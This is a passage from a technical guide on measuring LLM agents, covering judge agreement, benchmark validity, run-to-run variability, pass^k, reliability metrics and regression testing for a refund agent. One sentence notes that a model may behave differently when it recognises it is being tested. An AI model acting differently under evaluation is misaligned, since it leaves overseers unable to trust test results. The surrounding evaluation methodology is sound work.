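A team that uses an LLM judge usually checks it by comparing its verdicts with people's. The percentage on which they agree can be badly misleading. If people mark 10 of 100 transcripts as failures and the judge passes all 100, they agree on 90% even though the judge has found none of the failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from two graders who pass transcripts at these same rates but independently of each other, then

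κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here people pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so the expected agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

A second judge passes 95% of good trials and 30% of bad ones. On the same mix of 90 good and 10 bad transcripts, it agrees with people 92.5% of the time, which looks only slightly better than the useless judge. Its kappa is 0.61, but kappa also depends on the share of bad trials in the sample. If only 2% are bad, the same judge's kappa falls to 0.32. The team should report the two underlying rates, 95% and 30%, along with kappa.

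Those rates also determine how much of a regression the judge can reveal. If a proportion *p* of an agent's trials are good, the judge passes

*q* = 0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.65*p*.

If a judge passes 95% of correct trials and 30% of incorrect ones, it passes 88.5% of trials for a version that is right 90% of the time and 82% for one that is right 80% of the time. A true drop of 10 points therefore appears as 6.5. In general, the measured drop equals the true drop multiplied by the difference between the judge's pass rates on correct and incorrect trials. A judge that passes everything can't detect any regression, because that difference is zero.

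The team can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed drop by 0.65. This magnifies the random error too, so it doesn't make the test more sensitive. It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose version B's wrong replies are more persuasive, and the judge passes 60% of them instead of 30%. It then passes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 88%, of B's trials, and the real ten-point drop shows up as only half a point. A team that changes the model should check the judge again on transcripts from the new version.

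The judge also marks some good trials as failures. If all 50 regression tasks depended on this judge, it would fail even a perfect agent on two or three of them in a typical run, and the agent would pass all 50 less than 8% of the time. This is another reason to check the payments with code.

Estimating the two rates takes more failed trials than an ordinary sample contains. A random sample of 100 transcripts might include ten failures, and an estimate of 30% based on ten cases has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 60 failures, the standard error is about 6 points. To get more failures, the team can collect old incidents and altered reference solutions, though invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

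Human grades need checking too. Caban cites a study in which two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. The best automatic grader, a single LLM judge, reached 0.567 against the humans, a panel of three models reached 0.432, and a search for matching text reached 0.049. Caban also cites a study in which three psychiatrists rating AI replies about mental health agreed less than chance would predict. When human graders disagree that much, an automatic judge has no shared human standard to match, and the team would first have to clarify what a good reply is.

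Caban proposes an agreement coefficient of at least 0.80 for any score used to decide whether a system ships. The threshold is a convention, and a judge with a kappa of 0.61 wouldn't meet it. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance agreement, so readers can't compare them with any such threshold. Caban also had three language models classify the same papers and quote supporting passages, and 8–10% of the quotations weren't in the papers. A team that asks its judge to quote the transcript can check for this error with a few lines of code.

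A grader written in code can give the same answer the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In Caban's example, a grader that searches for "Paris" always passes the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Repeating the test won't reveal the error, but comparing a sample of the grader's verdicts with a person's can.

### How the errors combine

Caban argues that faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the graders compound. In Caban's model, each of the three has a validity between 0 and 1, and their product is an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation. If task design preserves 70% of the signal, simulation 80% and grading 75%, at most 42% remains.

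Caban presents this as a heuristic. The three values measure different things: how closely the tasks match the intended ability, how well simulated results match real ones, and how far graders agree. Their product therefore has no clear meaning. The limit also assumes that the faults are independent. Caban couldn't calculate the product for any of the published benchmarks examined, because none had a suitable measure of its graders' validity. Caban also wrongly gives τ-bench's retail tasks a validity of 0.62, based on the 38% of airline tasks that a silent agent passes. A silent agent passes 6% of the retail tasks, which gives a validity of 0.94 by the same method.

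Multiplication does work for a single well-defined quantity, such as the size of a regression. Suppose version B is 10 points worse than version A with real customers. A fifth of the extra failures happen only when a customer gives the wrong order number, which the simulated customers never do, so 8 points remain. One task in ten passes whatever the agent does, which leaves 7.2. The judge's errors reduce that to 0.65 × 7.2, or about 4.7 points. Together, the three faults hide more than half of the regression, though each is modest on its own. The calculation assumes that the faults are unrelated. If the tasks that always pass are also the ones where version B would have failed, the faults hide even more of the regression.

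### Whether the score predicts anything outside the test

Even after a team repairs every task and grader, its benchmark may measure something its customers don't care about, so the team has to check scores against an outside standard. The most careful recent comparison for agents is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes meant to resolve issues in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would accept each change into their project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

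The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. This time they accepted only 68%, so their decisions were far from perfectly consistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected changes were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests didn't detect it.

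This doesn't prove that the models couldn't have produced acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. METR concludes that a 60% score doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues, but says that benchmarks can still be useful for comparing models.

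For a team choosing between two versions, the absolute score matters less than whether a five-point gain on the test means a similar gain in real work. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the leading model of each period, the difference fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are consistent with real work improving as fast as test scores or much more slowly.

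One response is to build maintainers' own standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, describes tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each defined what they would accept in their own projects and spent over 40 hours per task. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and a maintainer's decision on a particular day can still differ from a written definition of acceptable code.

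For agents that talk to customers, the nearest equivalent is to compare simulated customers with real people. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that did this on τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so the refund team's score may be least accurate for the customers its agent serves worst.

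Published comparisons between test scores and results in production are hard to find, perhaps because companies keep both private. In one anecdote from Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests used short, single-step problems, while the model's gains were on longer ones. A similar mismatch could also hide a decline.

The refund team can make its own comparison of test and live results. Each month it draws 400 live refund requests at random, and two employees who know the policy decide whether the agent handled each one correctly. If the true error rate is about 4%, the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The team then compares live errors with test errors for each kind of request. If partial returns fail 2% of the time in the test and 9% in live use, it knows to rewrite the test tasks for partial returns.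 The team sees live results only for versions it released, so it never learns whether the versions its tests blocked would have done badly.

### A validity argument for the refund agent

Before relying on the score, the team should write down what it thinks the score shows and what would change its mind. For example, it might claim that version B reaches the right outcome for at least 90% of customers who ask for a refund under the current policy.

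The evidence is a score of 94% on the 200 held-out tasks, which the team ran once, after it finished tuning. An agent that does nothing scores only 3%, because the graders now check replies. An agent that always pays a refund fails every task in which a refund would be wrong. Code checks every payment, and the judge's verdicts on replies agree closely with those of two employees.

The strongest alternative explanation for version B's 94% score is that the simulated customers are too helpful. They give the right order number in their first message and answer every question clearly, so the test may be easier than the job version B will do in the shop. None of the evidence so far counts against this, because every trial used the same kind of customer. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and checking for that requires different evidence.

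To test the rival explanation, the team writes 100 new tasks, each in two versions with the same order, policy and correct refund. In the first version, the customer is helpful. In the second, the customer gives a wrong order number or describes the purchase vaguely, in words taken from real support tickets. The scores on the two versions should be close if the claim is right, and the second should be clearly lower if the rival explanation is right.

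The team can work out in advance what score would count against its claim. Suppose its tickets show that 30% of real customers are unhelpful in this way, and version B handles 95% of helpful customers correctly. To reach 90% overall, it must handle at least 78% of the others correctly, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.78 is about 0.90. With 100 tasks, the standard error near that point is about 4 points. A score below 70% would count against the claim, and one above 86% would support it. If the score fell in between, the team would need to write more tasks.

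## Measuring how consistently the agent behaves

Version B's 94% came from a single run of the 200 held-out tasks. If the team reran the same agent on the same tasks, the total would probably move by a point or two. More individual tasks would switch between passing and failing than that change suggests, because most of the switches would cancel out. The change in the total reflects how reliable the measurement is, but customers notice how reliable the agent is, which is reflected in the switches on individual tasks.

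### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, combining three models with two agent harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between its runs.

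The gap between the highest and lowest scores depends partly on the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. A developer who rewords a prompt, runs the benchmark once and gains 2 points therefore has little evidence that the new wording helped.

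Setting the temperature to zero left the standard deviation of the scores the same or raised it in all six pairings of a model with a harness. It also reduced the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. A team that chooses temperature zero to make its tests repeatable may therefore make the agent worse without making the results more consistent.

In the same harness, two DeepSWE-preview transcripts first differed at a median of the fifth token, 0.5% of the way through. At temperature zero, the median was the 56th token. Each token influences the ones after it, so a trivial difference can change the result. In one example at temperature zero, two transcripts of a model adding a feature to Django, a web framework, were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".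 The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

All three models have open weights and were well below the frontier. The best averaged 63.8%, while leading commercial models at the time scored about 80%. Newer studies show that stronger models vary too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports five runs each for seven models on 100 hard programming tasks in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but did so in all five runs on only nine. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 36 and 15, and Claude Fable 5.1's were 25 and one. The benchmark's developers chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so these agents would probably be more consistent on ordinary work.

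An agent's total score can stay stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. Of the seven models, Fable 5.1 varied the most on individual tasks but the least in total score, with a 95% interval of ±0.4 points for run-to-run noise. Gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Luck probably helped too, since task-level variation this large, if independent across 100 tasks, would normally give an interval of about ±1.5 points.

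There is some evidence from outside programming that stronger models are more consistent. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided whether financial data contained a real pattern, with three runs on each of 20 data sets that contained none. All three conclusions matched for 80% of the data sets with Opus, 85% with Sol and 70% with Terra, but only 45% with Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Bjarnason's study. When the data contained a weak real pattern, Qwen's three runs agreed 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 data sets per condition.

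Scores on small groups of tasks can vary much more between runs than the score on a whole benchmark. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of one coding model at temperature zero gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks, and one project's score went from 30% to 0%. The refund team would see similar variation if it reported a separate score for, say, its 20 gift refunds.

Some of the variation comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.21 points across three complete runs of a GPT-5.4 agent. When an LLM judge graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4 transcripts three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. Regrading old transcripts costs far less than running the agent again, and it lets a team measure how much of the noise comes from its judge.

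### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k repeated trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can request several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company wants every customer with the same request to get the right result.

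To estimate them, the team runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. For one task,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team then averages each figure over all tasks. The formula for pass^k considers every possible group of k trials and finds the share in which all succeeded. Suppose Dana's jacket task succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to choose three trials, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Pass@3 is 100%, because only two trials failed and every group of three must contain a success.

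Raising a task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For a task with 5 successes in 10 trials, this shortcut gives a pass^5 of 3.1%, while the formula gives 0.4%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the equivalent shortcut underestimates pass@k.

It is a mistake to calculate pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all k trials, from its average score on the whole benchmark. In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had been equally likely to pass every task, and 61.2% if it had passed the same tasks every time. Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%, so repeated trials were needed to show that the model was consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

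Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that m should be fairly large compared with k. A refund left in the database by an earlier trial would break this independence. So would counting separate checks on a single answer as separate attempts, an error the paper sets out to correct.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in its better harness, solved 34.4% of tasks on average in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Their introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but according to the detailed results, that is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. For DeepSWE-preview, the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

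Which measure to use depends on what happens when an attempt fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* suggests that a user who can check several attempts would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, which solves more tasks at least once, while a user who needs a single attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra. Every failed attempt by a refund agent does harm unless something checks the payment before it goes out, so its team should use pass^k.

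### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 90% of trials on the 200 held-out tasks. One always passes the same 180 tasks and always fails the other 20, so its pass^8 is 90%. The other has a 90% chance of passing each task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Both agents mishandle one request in ten, so the lower pass^8 doesn't mean that the second agent fails more customers.

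The steady agent fails on 20 identifiable cases, which the team can fix or send to an employee. Until then, every customer with such a request gets the wrong result, even after trying again. If the failures all involve one kind of order, the same customers may be affected repeatedly.

The team has no such workaround for the erratic agent, and debugging it can be misleading. If an engineer rewords the prompt for a failed task and reruns it, the task will pass 90% of the time even if the new wording does nothing. But a second attempt usually succeeds. If the harness can check each proposed refund against the warehouse record before paying, it can reject a wrong proposal and have the agent try again.

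Both agents score about 90% on a single run, so telling them apart takes a second run. The steady agent gets the same result both times on every task, while the erratic agent gets different results on about 36 of the 200.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a less consistent agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using Claude Code as its harness, solved 11 of 34 hard planning tasks at least once in three runs, but only one of them all three times.

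### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k covers repeated trials under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues use 12 measures to cover all four parts of their definition of reliability. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated trials |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How often each trial uses each type of action |
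| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each trial |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without tool failures |
| Robustness | Environment | Success with and without changed data formats |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success on original and rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
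| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Trials with and without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules were |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of successful trials on task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. The steady refund agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent's true value is 0.64, though with five trials per task it would score about 0.71 on average, because a few trials tend to look more consistent than the agent is. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate.

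The researchers measure robustness by changing the conditions and dividing the new success rate by the original one, capping the result at 1. If the refund agent passes 90% of tasks as written and 81% when they are rephrased, its prompt robustness is 0.9.

GPT-4o rephrased each task in five ways, imitating real users with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. The versions should keep the original meaning, but one of the paper's examples does not. The original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rephrased version gives the country as France and the capital as Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either fact. Other versions could change the task in the same way. A refund team that uses this test should have a person check the rephrased requests.

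The environment test keeps the information the same but changes its form. It may reorder fields, rename `flight_number` to `flightNumber` or turn 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM. An agent that looks for a value in a fixed position, or expects one exact name, will fail.

The fault test makes tool calls fail with errors such as timeouts and refused connections. It selects 20% of calls for a fault, but the agent probably receives fewer errors than that. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries each selected call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the real test worked this way, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

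To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. A refund agent that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an employee decide which refunds to check. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between confidence and result, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

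To measure safety, an LLM judge checks the transcript for broken rules and rates their severity. Minor violations get a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and the most severe 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of trials with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave the safety score out of their overall average, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety. If safety were one of four equally weighted groups in that average, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would score 0.99 for safety and lose only 0.0025 overall. The safety score itself can also hide rare catastrophes, because an agent with only minor violations in 4% of trials would score 0.99 too. Teams therefore need to look at the frequency and severity of violations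 separately, and a small test may miss rare violations.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They dropped the other 24 because another team had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

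Their main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. But the two are in different units, so a rise of 0.1 in the reliability score doesn't represent the same progress as a 10-point rise in accuracy, and the size of the lag has no clear meaning.

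The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency, the part closest to the refund team's concern, counts for one-ninth, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the overall score by only 0.03. Another two-ninths comes from the fault and environment tests, where most models were already close to the maximum. The score excludes safety, which improved noticeably in recent models, so including it would probably make progress look somewhat faster.

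Some of the lag may come from the formula for outcome consistency. Suppose the old model solved a task one time in ten and the new one solves it half the time. The new model is clearly better, and pass^5 rises from almost zero to 3%, but outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. The predictability part consists only of the Brier score, which tends to reward accuracy. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.91 when it is right 90% of the time. The overall score therefore depends on accuracy, though the researchers intended their measures to be independent of it.

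The results for individual measures don't depend on the weights, and they support the narrower claim that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee improvement on every measure. Even the newest models had only modest outcome consistency, and they didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each trial but in a different order, which matters little to a team that grades outcomes. Several models did worse on GAIA when the researchers rephrased the questions. Calibration improved, especially in Claude models, but on GAIA the models got no better at giving lower confidence ratings to the tasks they failed.

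One objection is that these measures will become unnecessary as agents improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect. The objection is partly right about very accurate agents. With a 94% success rate, the refund agent's outcome consistency can't be below 0.77, whereas an agent with a 50% success rate could score anything from 0 to 1. But at 0.77, every customer could still have a 6% chance of a wrong result, and high accuracy on the original tasks doesn't show how the agent will behave when customers phrase their requests differently.

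The study has other limits. It uses only one harness per benchmark, and the CORE-Bench results showed how much a harness can matter. An LLM judge assessed safety, and 26 airline tasks can't represent customer service in general. Even so, the most common violation in those tasks was an incorrect charge or refund amount, which is directly relevant to the shop.

Other writers have adopted the separate measures without the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* calls for reporting how often all k trials succeed, and adds recoverability and governability to the Princeton list.

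The refund team can start with five trials of each held-out task, and report the success rate, pass^5 and the tasks with mixed results. It can then rerun them with rephrased requests and with tool failures. It should also add a failure that the Princeton pseudocode doesn't create. In the pseudocode, a failed call never reaches the tool, so trying again is safe. In the shop, the payment system might pay Dana's $60 and then time out before confirming. An agent that simply tries again will refund the jacket twice. The test must therefore carry out the payment, hide the confirmation and count the refunds in the database.

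## Deciding whether a new version is worse

Version A hasn't attempted the tasks on which version B scored 94%, so the team can't tell from that score whether B is better or worse. Suppose the team writes 200 new held-out tasks, which turn out to be harder, and runs both versions on them once. Version A passes 180 and version B passes 172. The team has to decide whether the fall from 90% to 86% is a real regression or bad luck.

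### Comparing the versions task by task

Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the team can see which results changed.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 166 | 14 |
| A fails | 6 | 14 |

B breaks 14 tasks that A passed and fixes 6 that A failed. The other 180 tasks came out the same way for both, so they don't help to show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each changed task is as likely to be a fix as a breakage, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, works out how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is

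(38,760 + 15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.058.

An uneven split could favor either version, so the team doubles this probability to get a p-value of about 0.12. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the difference is not statistically significant.

The team also needs to know how large the fall could be. It scores each task −1 if B broke it, +1 if B fixed it and 0 otherwise. The average is −8/200, or −4 points, and its standard error is

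√(20 − 8²/200) / 200 = 2.2 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, from about −8.3 to +0.3 points. If A and B had each attempted a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error would have been 3.2 points and the interval −10.4 to +2.4. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval because hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions.

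Pairing works only if both versions face the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes abandoning a planned paired comparison because one system received an altered copy of the code and the other received the original, although the task labels matched. For the refund team, the order database, the date on the clock and the model playing the customer must be the same for A and B.

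### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The p-value of 0.12 means only that the test was too small to rule out luck. The interval includes a fall of eight points, so the lack of a significant difference is not a good reason to release version B. As Jarmak puts it, "Insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal." A smaller test would have made a significant result even less likely. If the team had used 20 tasks, and B had broken two and fixed one, the p-value would have been 1.

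A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to compare a new drug with an established one, requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Before the run, the team sets the largest drop it will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 3 points, B passes only if its whole interval lies above −3. The interval starts at −8.3, so B fails, even though the same data had seemed to support a release.

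This doesn't prove that B is worse, since the interval also includes zero. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression-testing agents, allows a test to end in pass, fail or inconclusive. The right verdict on version B is inconclusive, which means that the team needs more trials.

The team should base the margin on how much harm a drop would do. If the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, a 3-point drop means 300 more customers get a wrong result. Jarmak advises choosing the smallest change that would alter the decision and writing it down before the results arrive. The team should also occasionally compare a candidate with an older version, because five releases that are each 2 points worse could all pass against the version just before them and leave the agent 10 points worse.

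A 3-point margin is very hard to meet with only 200 tasks. Even if B broke ten tasks and fixed ten, the confidence interval would run from −4.4 to +4.4 points, and B would fail because the lower end is below −3. To pass, B would have to beat A by about 1.4 points. The team needs either a wider margin or a larger test, and should work this out before running anything.

### How large the test must be

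A test's power is the probability that it detects a drop of a given size when the drop is real. Suppose the team wants 80% power to detect a fall from 90% to 87%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version attempts its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The drop is squared in the denominator, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

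Pairing roughly halves the number of tasks needed. If 10% of tasks change result between versions, as they did here, the expression in the second bracket falls from 0.203 to 0.099 and the team needs about 860 tasks. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin needs about 870 paired tasks to have an 80% chance of passing a new version that is as good as the old one. Miller gets 969 from slightly different assumptions and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions.

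With 200 paired tasks, the refund team would detect a true 3-point fall only about one time in four, and when it did, it would overestimate the fall. For example, if the results of 20 tasks change, B has to break at least 15 of them before McNemar's test gives a p-value below 5%. Breaking 15 tasks and fixing the other 5 is a net fall of 5 points. Jarmak warns of both problems in small studies generally.

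Running each task several times also helps, but only up to a point. A and B may differ on a task because one version truly handles it better or because one got lucky, and extra trials average out only the luck. The team can measure the luck by running version A twice. Suppose 6% of tasks change result between those two runs, and version B is about as variable. With K trials per task, the 0.099 becomes 0.039 + 0.060/K.

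| Trials per task | Tasks needed | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 860 | 860 |
| 5 | 450 | 2,230 |
| 10 | 390 | 3,930 |

Repeated trials therefore save the work of writing more tasks, but they require more model calls. If the team has only its 200 tasks, running each one five times would reduce the smallest drop it can reliably detect from 6.2 points to 4.5, and no number of trials would bring it below 3.9. In Miller's worked example, which has 198 questions and where each answer varies much more by chance, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

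The limit applies because the 200 tasks represent a much larger population of refund requests. It does not apply to the 50 regression tasks, because the team wants to know only whether B still handles those particular cases. The team can measure that as precisely as it likes by running enough repeated trials.

Lowering the model's temperature is a poor substitute for running more trials. Miller uses a simple true-or-false test to show that it can turn random variation in the answers to each question into larger differences between questions, which repeated trials can't remove. In that example, the smallest achievable variance triples. The team would also be testing an agent it doesn't plan to release.

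### Ten trials of one task are not ten tasks

Suppose the team runs 20 tasks ten times each and the agent passes 180 of the 200 trials. If the team treats these as 200 independent results, the standard error is 2.1 points. But if the agent gets the same result every time it runs a given task, the team has only 20 independent results, and the true standard error is 6.7 points. Averaging the trials within each task and treating each average as a single observation corrects this. The scores are then fractions, so the team compares the average difference per task instead of using McNemar's test.

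In one of Jarmak's experiments, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks scored from 0 to 1, mostly because it was ahead by 0.300 on a single task. Jarmak then reran everything three times and averaged the repeats, which left five paired observations. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. The difference on the single task disappeared because it had come from one unusually low score in the first run.

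Different tasks can also be too alike to count separately. Miller borrows a method from the social sciences for this, the *clustered standard error*. The analyst groups related tasks into clusters, adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, and squares the totals:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ (sum of deviations in the cluster)² ).

The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so it grows when scores on tasks in the same cluster rise and fall together. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

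Suppose ten of the 14 tasks B broke are variants of Dana's returned jacket, with other names and products, and that these ten are the only related tasks in the set. Treating them as a cluster raises the standard error of the comparison from 2.2 points to 5.1. B probably has one fault that the test counted ten times. That fault may be serious, but the ten failures are weak evidence of how B handles other requests.

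The effect can be large in real benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. For RACE-H, a reading test, clustering made only a 10% difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, attributes the threefold increase in DROP to sampling one item repeatedly, but Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage. Repetition can have an effect of that size too, as the 20-task example shows.

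Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

The US standards agency NIST has issued more general guidance in a 2026 draft, *TEVV-Athlon*. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the draft divides an evaluation into stating its objectives, building a test that suits the context, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence. The paper itself relies on a separate framework called SMART for statistical methods, and on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for organisational matters such as accountability and change control. Miller is more useful for a team that wants a formula for its standard error.

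### Gates that block good versions

A release gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether to ship or block a new version. The simplest gate for the refund team's regression suite blocks any version that fails one of the 50 tasks. If the agent handles each task correctly 99% of the time, it passes all 50 in only 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of runs, so the gate blocks 39% of versions in which nothing has changed. If the team runs every task three times and requires every trial to pass, the gate blocks 78% of these unchanged versions. Engineers soon learn to rerun a blocked version until it passes, which can let worse versions through as well.

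Several rules reduce the false alarms. The table shows how often each would block a version if the other 49 tasks still passed 99% of the time.

| Rule | Nothing has changed | One task now always fails | One task now fails one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any failure | 39% | 100% | 51% |
| Retry a failed task once and block if it fails again | 0.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Block on three or more failures | 1.4% | 9% | 3% |
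| Run a failed task 20 more times and block if two or more of those fail | 0.8% | 100% | 19% |

A single retry almost eliminates false alarms, but it also hides intermittent faults. A task that fails one time in five is flagged only if it fails twice in a row, while customers who hit the fault don't get a second attempt. Allowing two failures is worse for catching faults. A version that refunds every double request twice would still pass 91% of the time, because the gate counts that failure the same as any other.

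Running 20 more trials after each failure is the best of the four. It adds only about ten trials per run on average, since 50 tasks with a 1% failure rate produce one failure every two runs. It still misses the intermittent fault four times in five on a single night, because the task usually passes its first trial and gets no follow-up. Over five nightly runs, it would catch the fault about two times in three.

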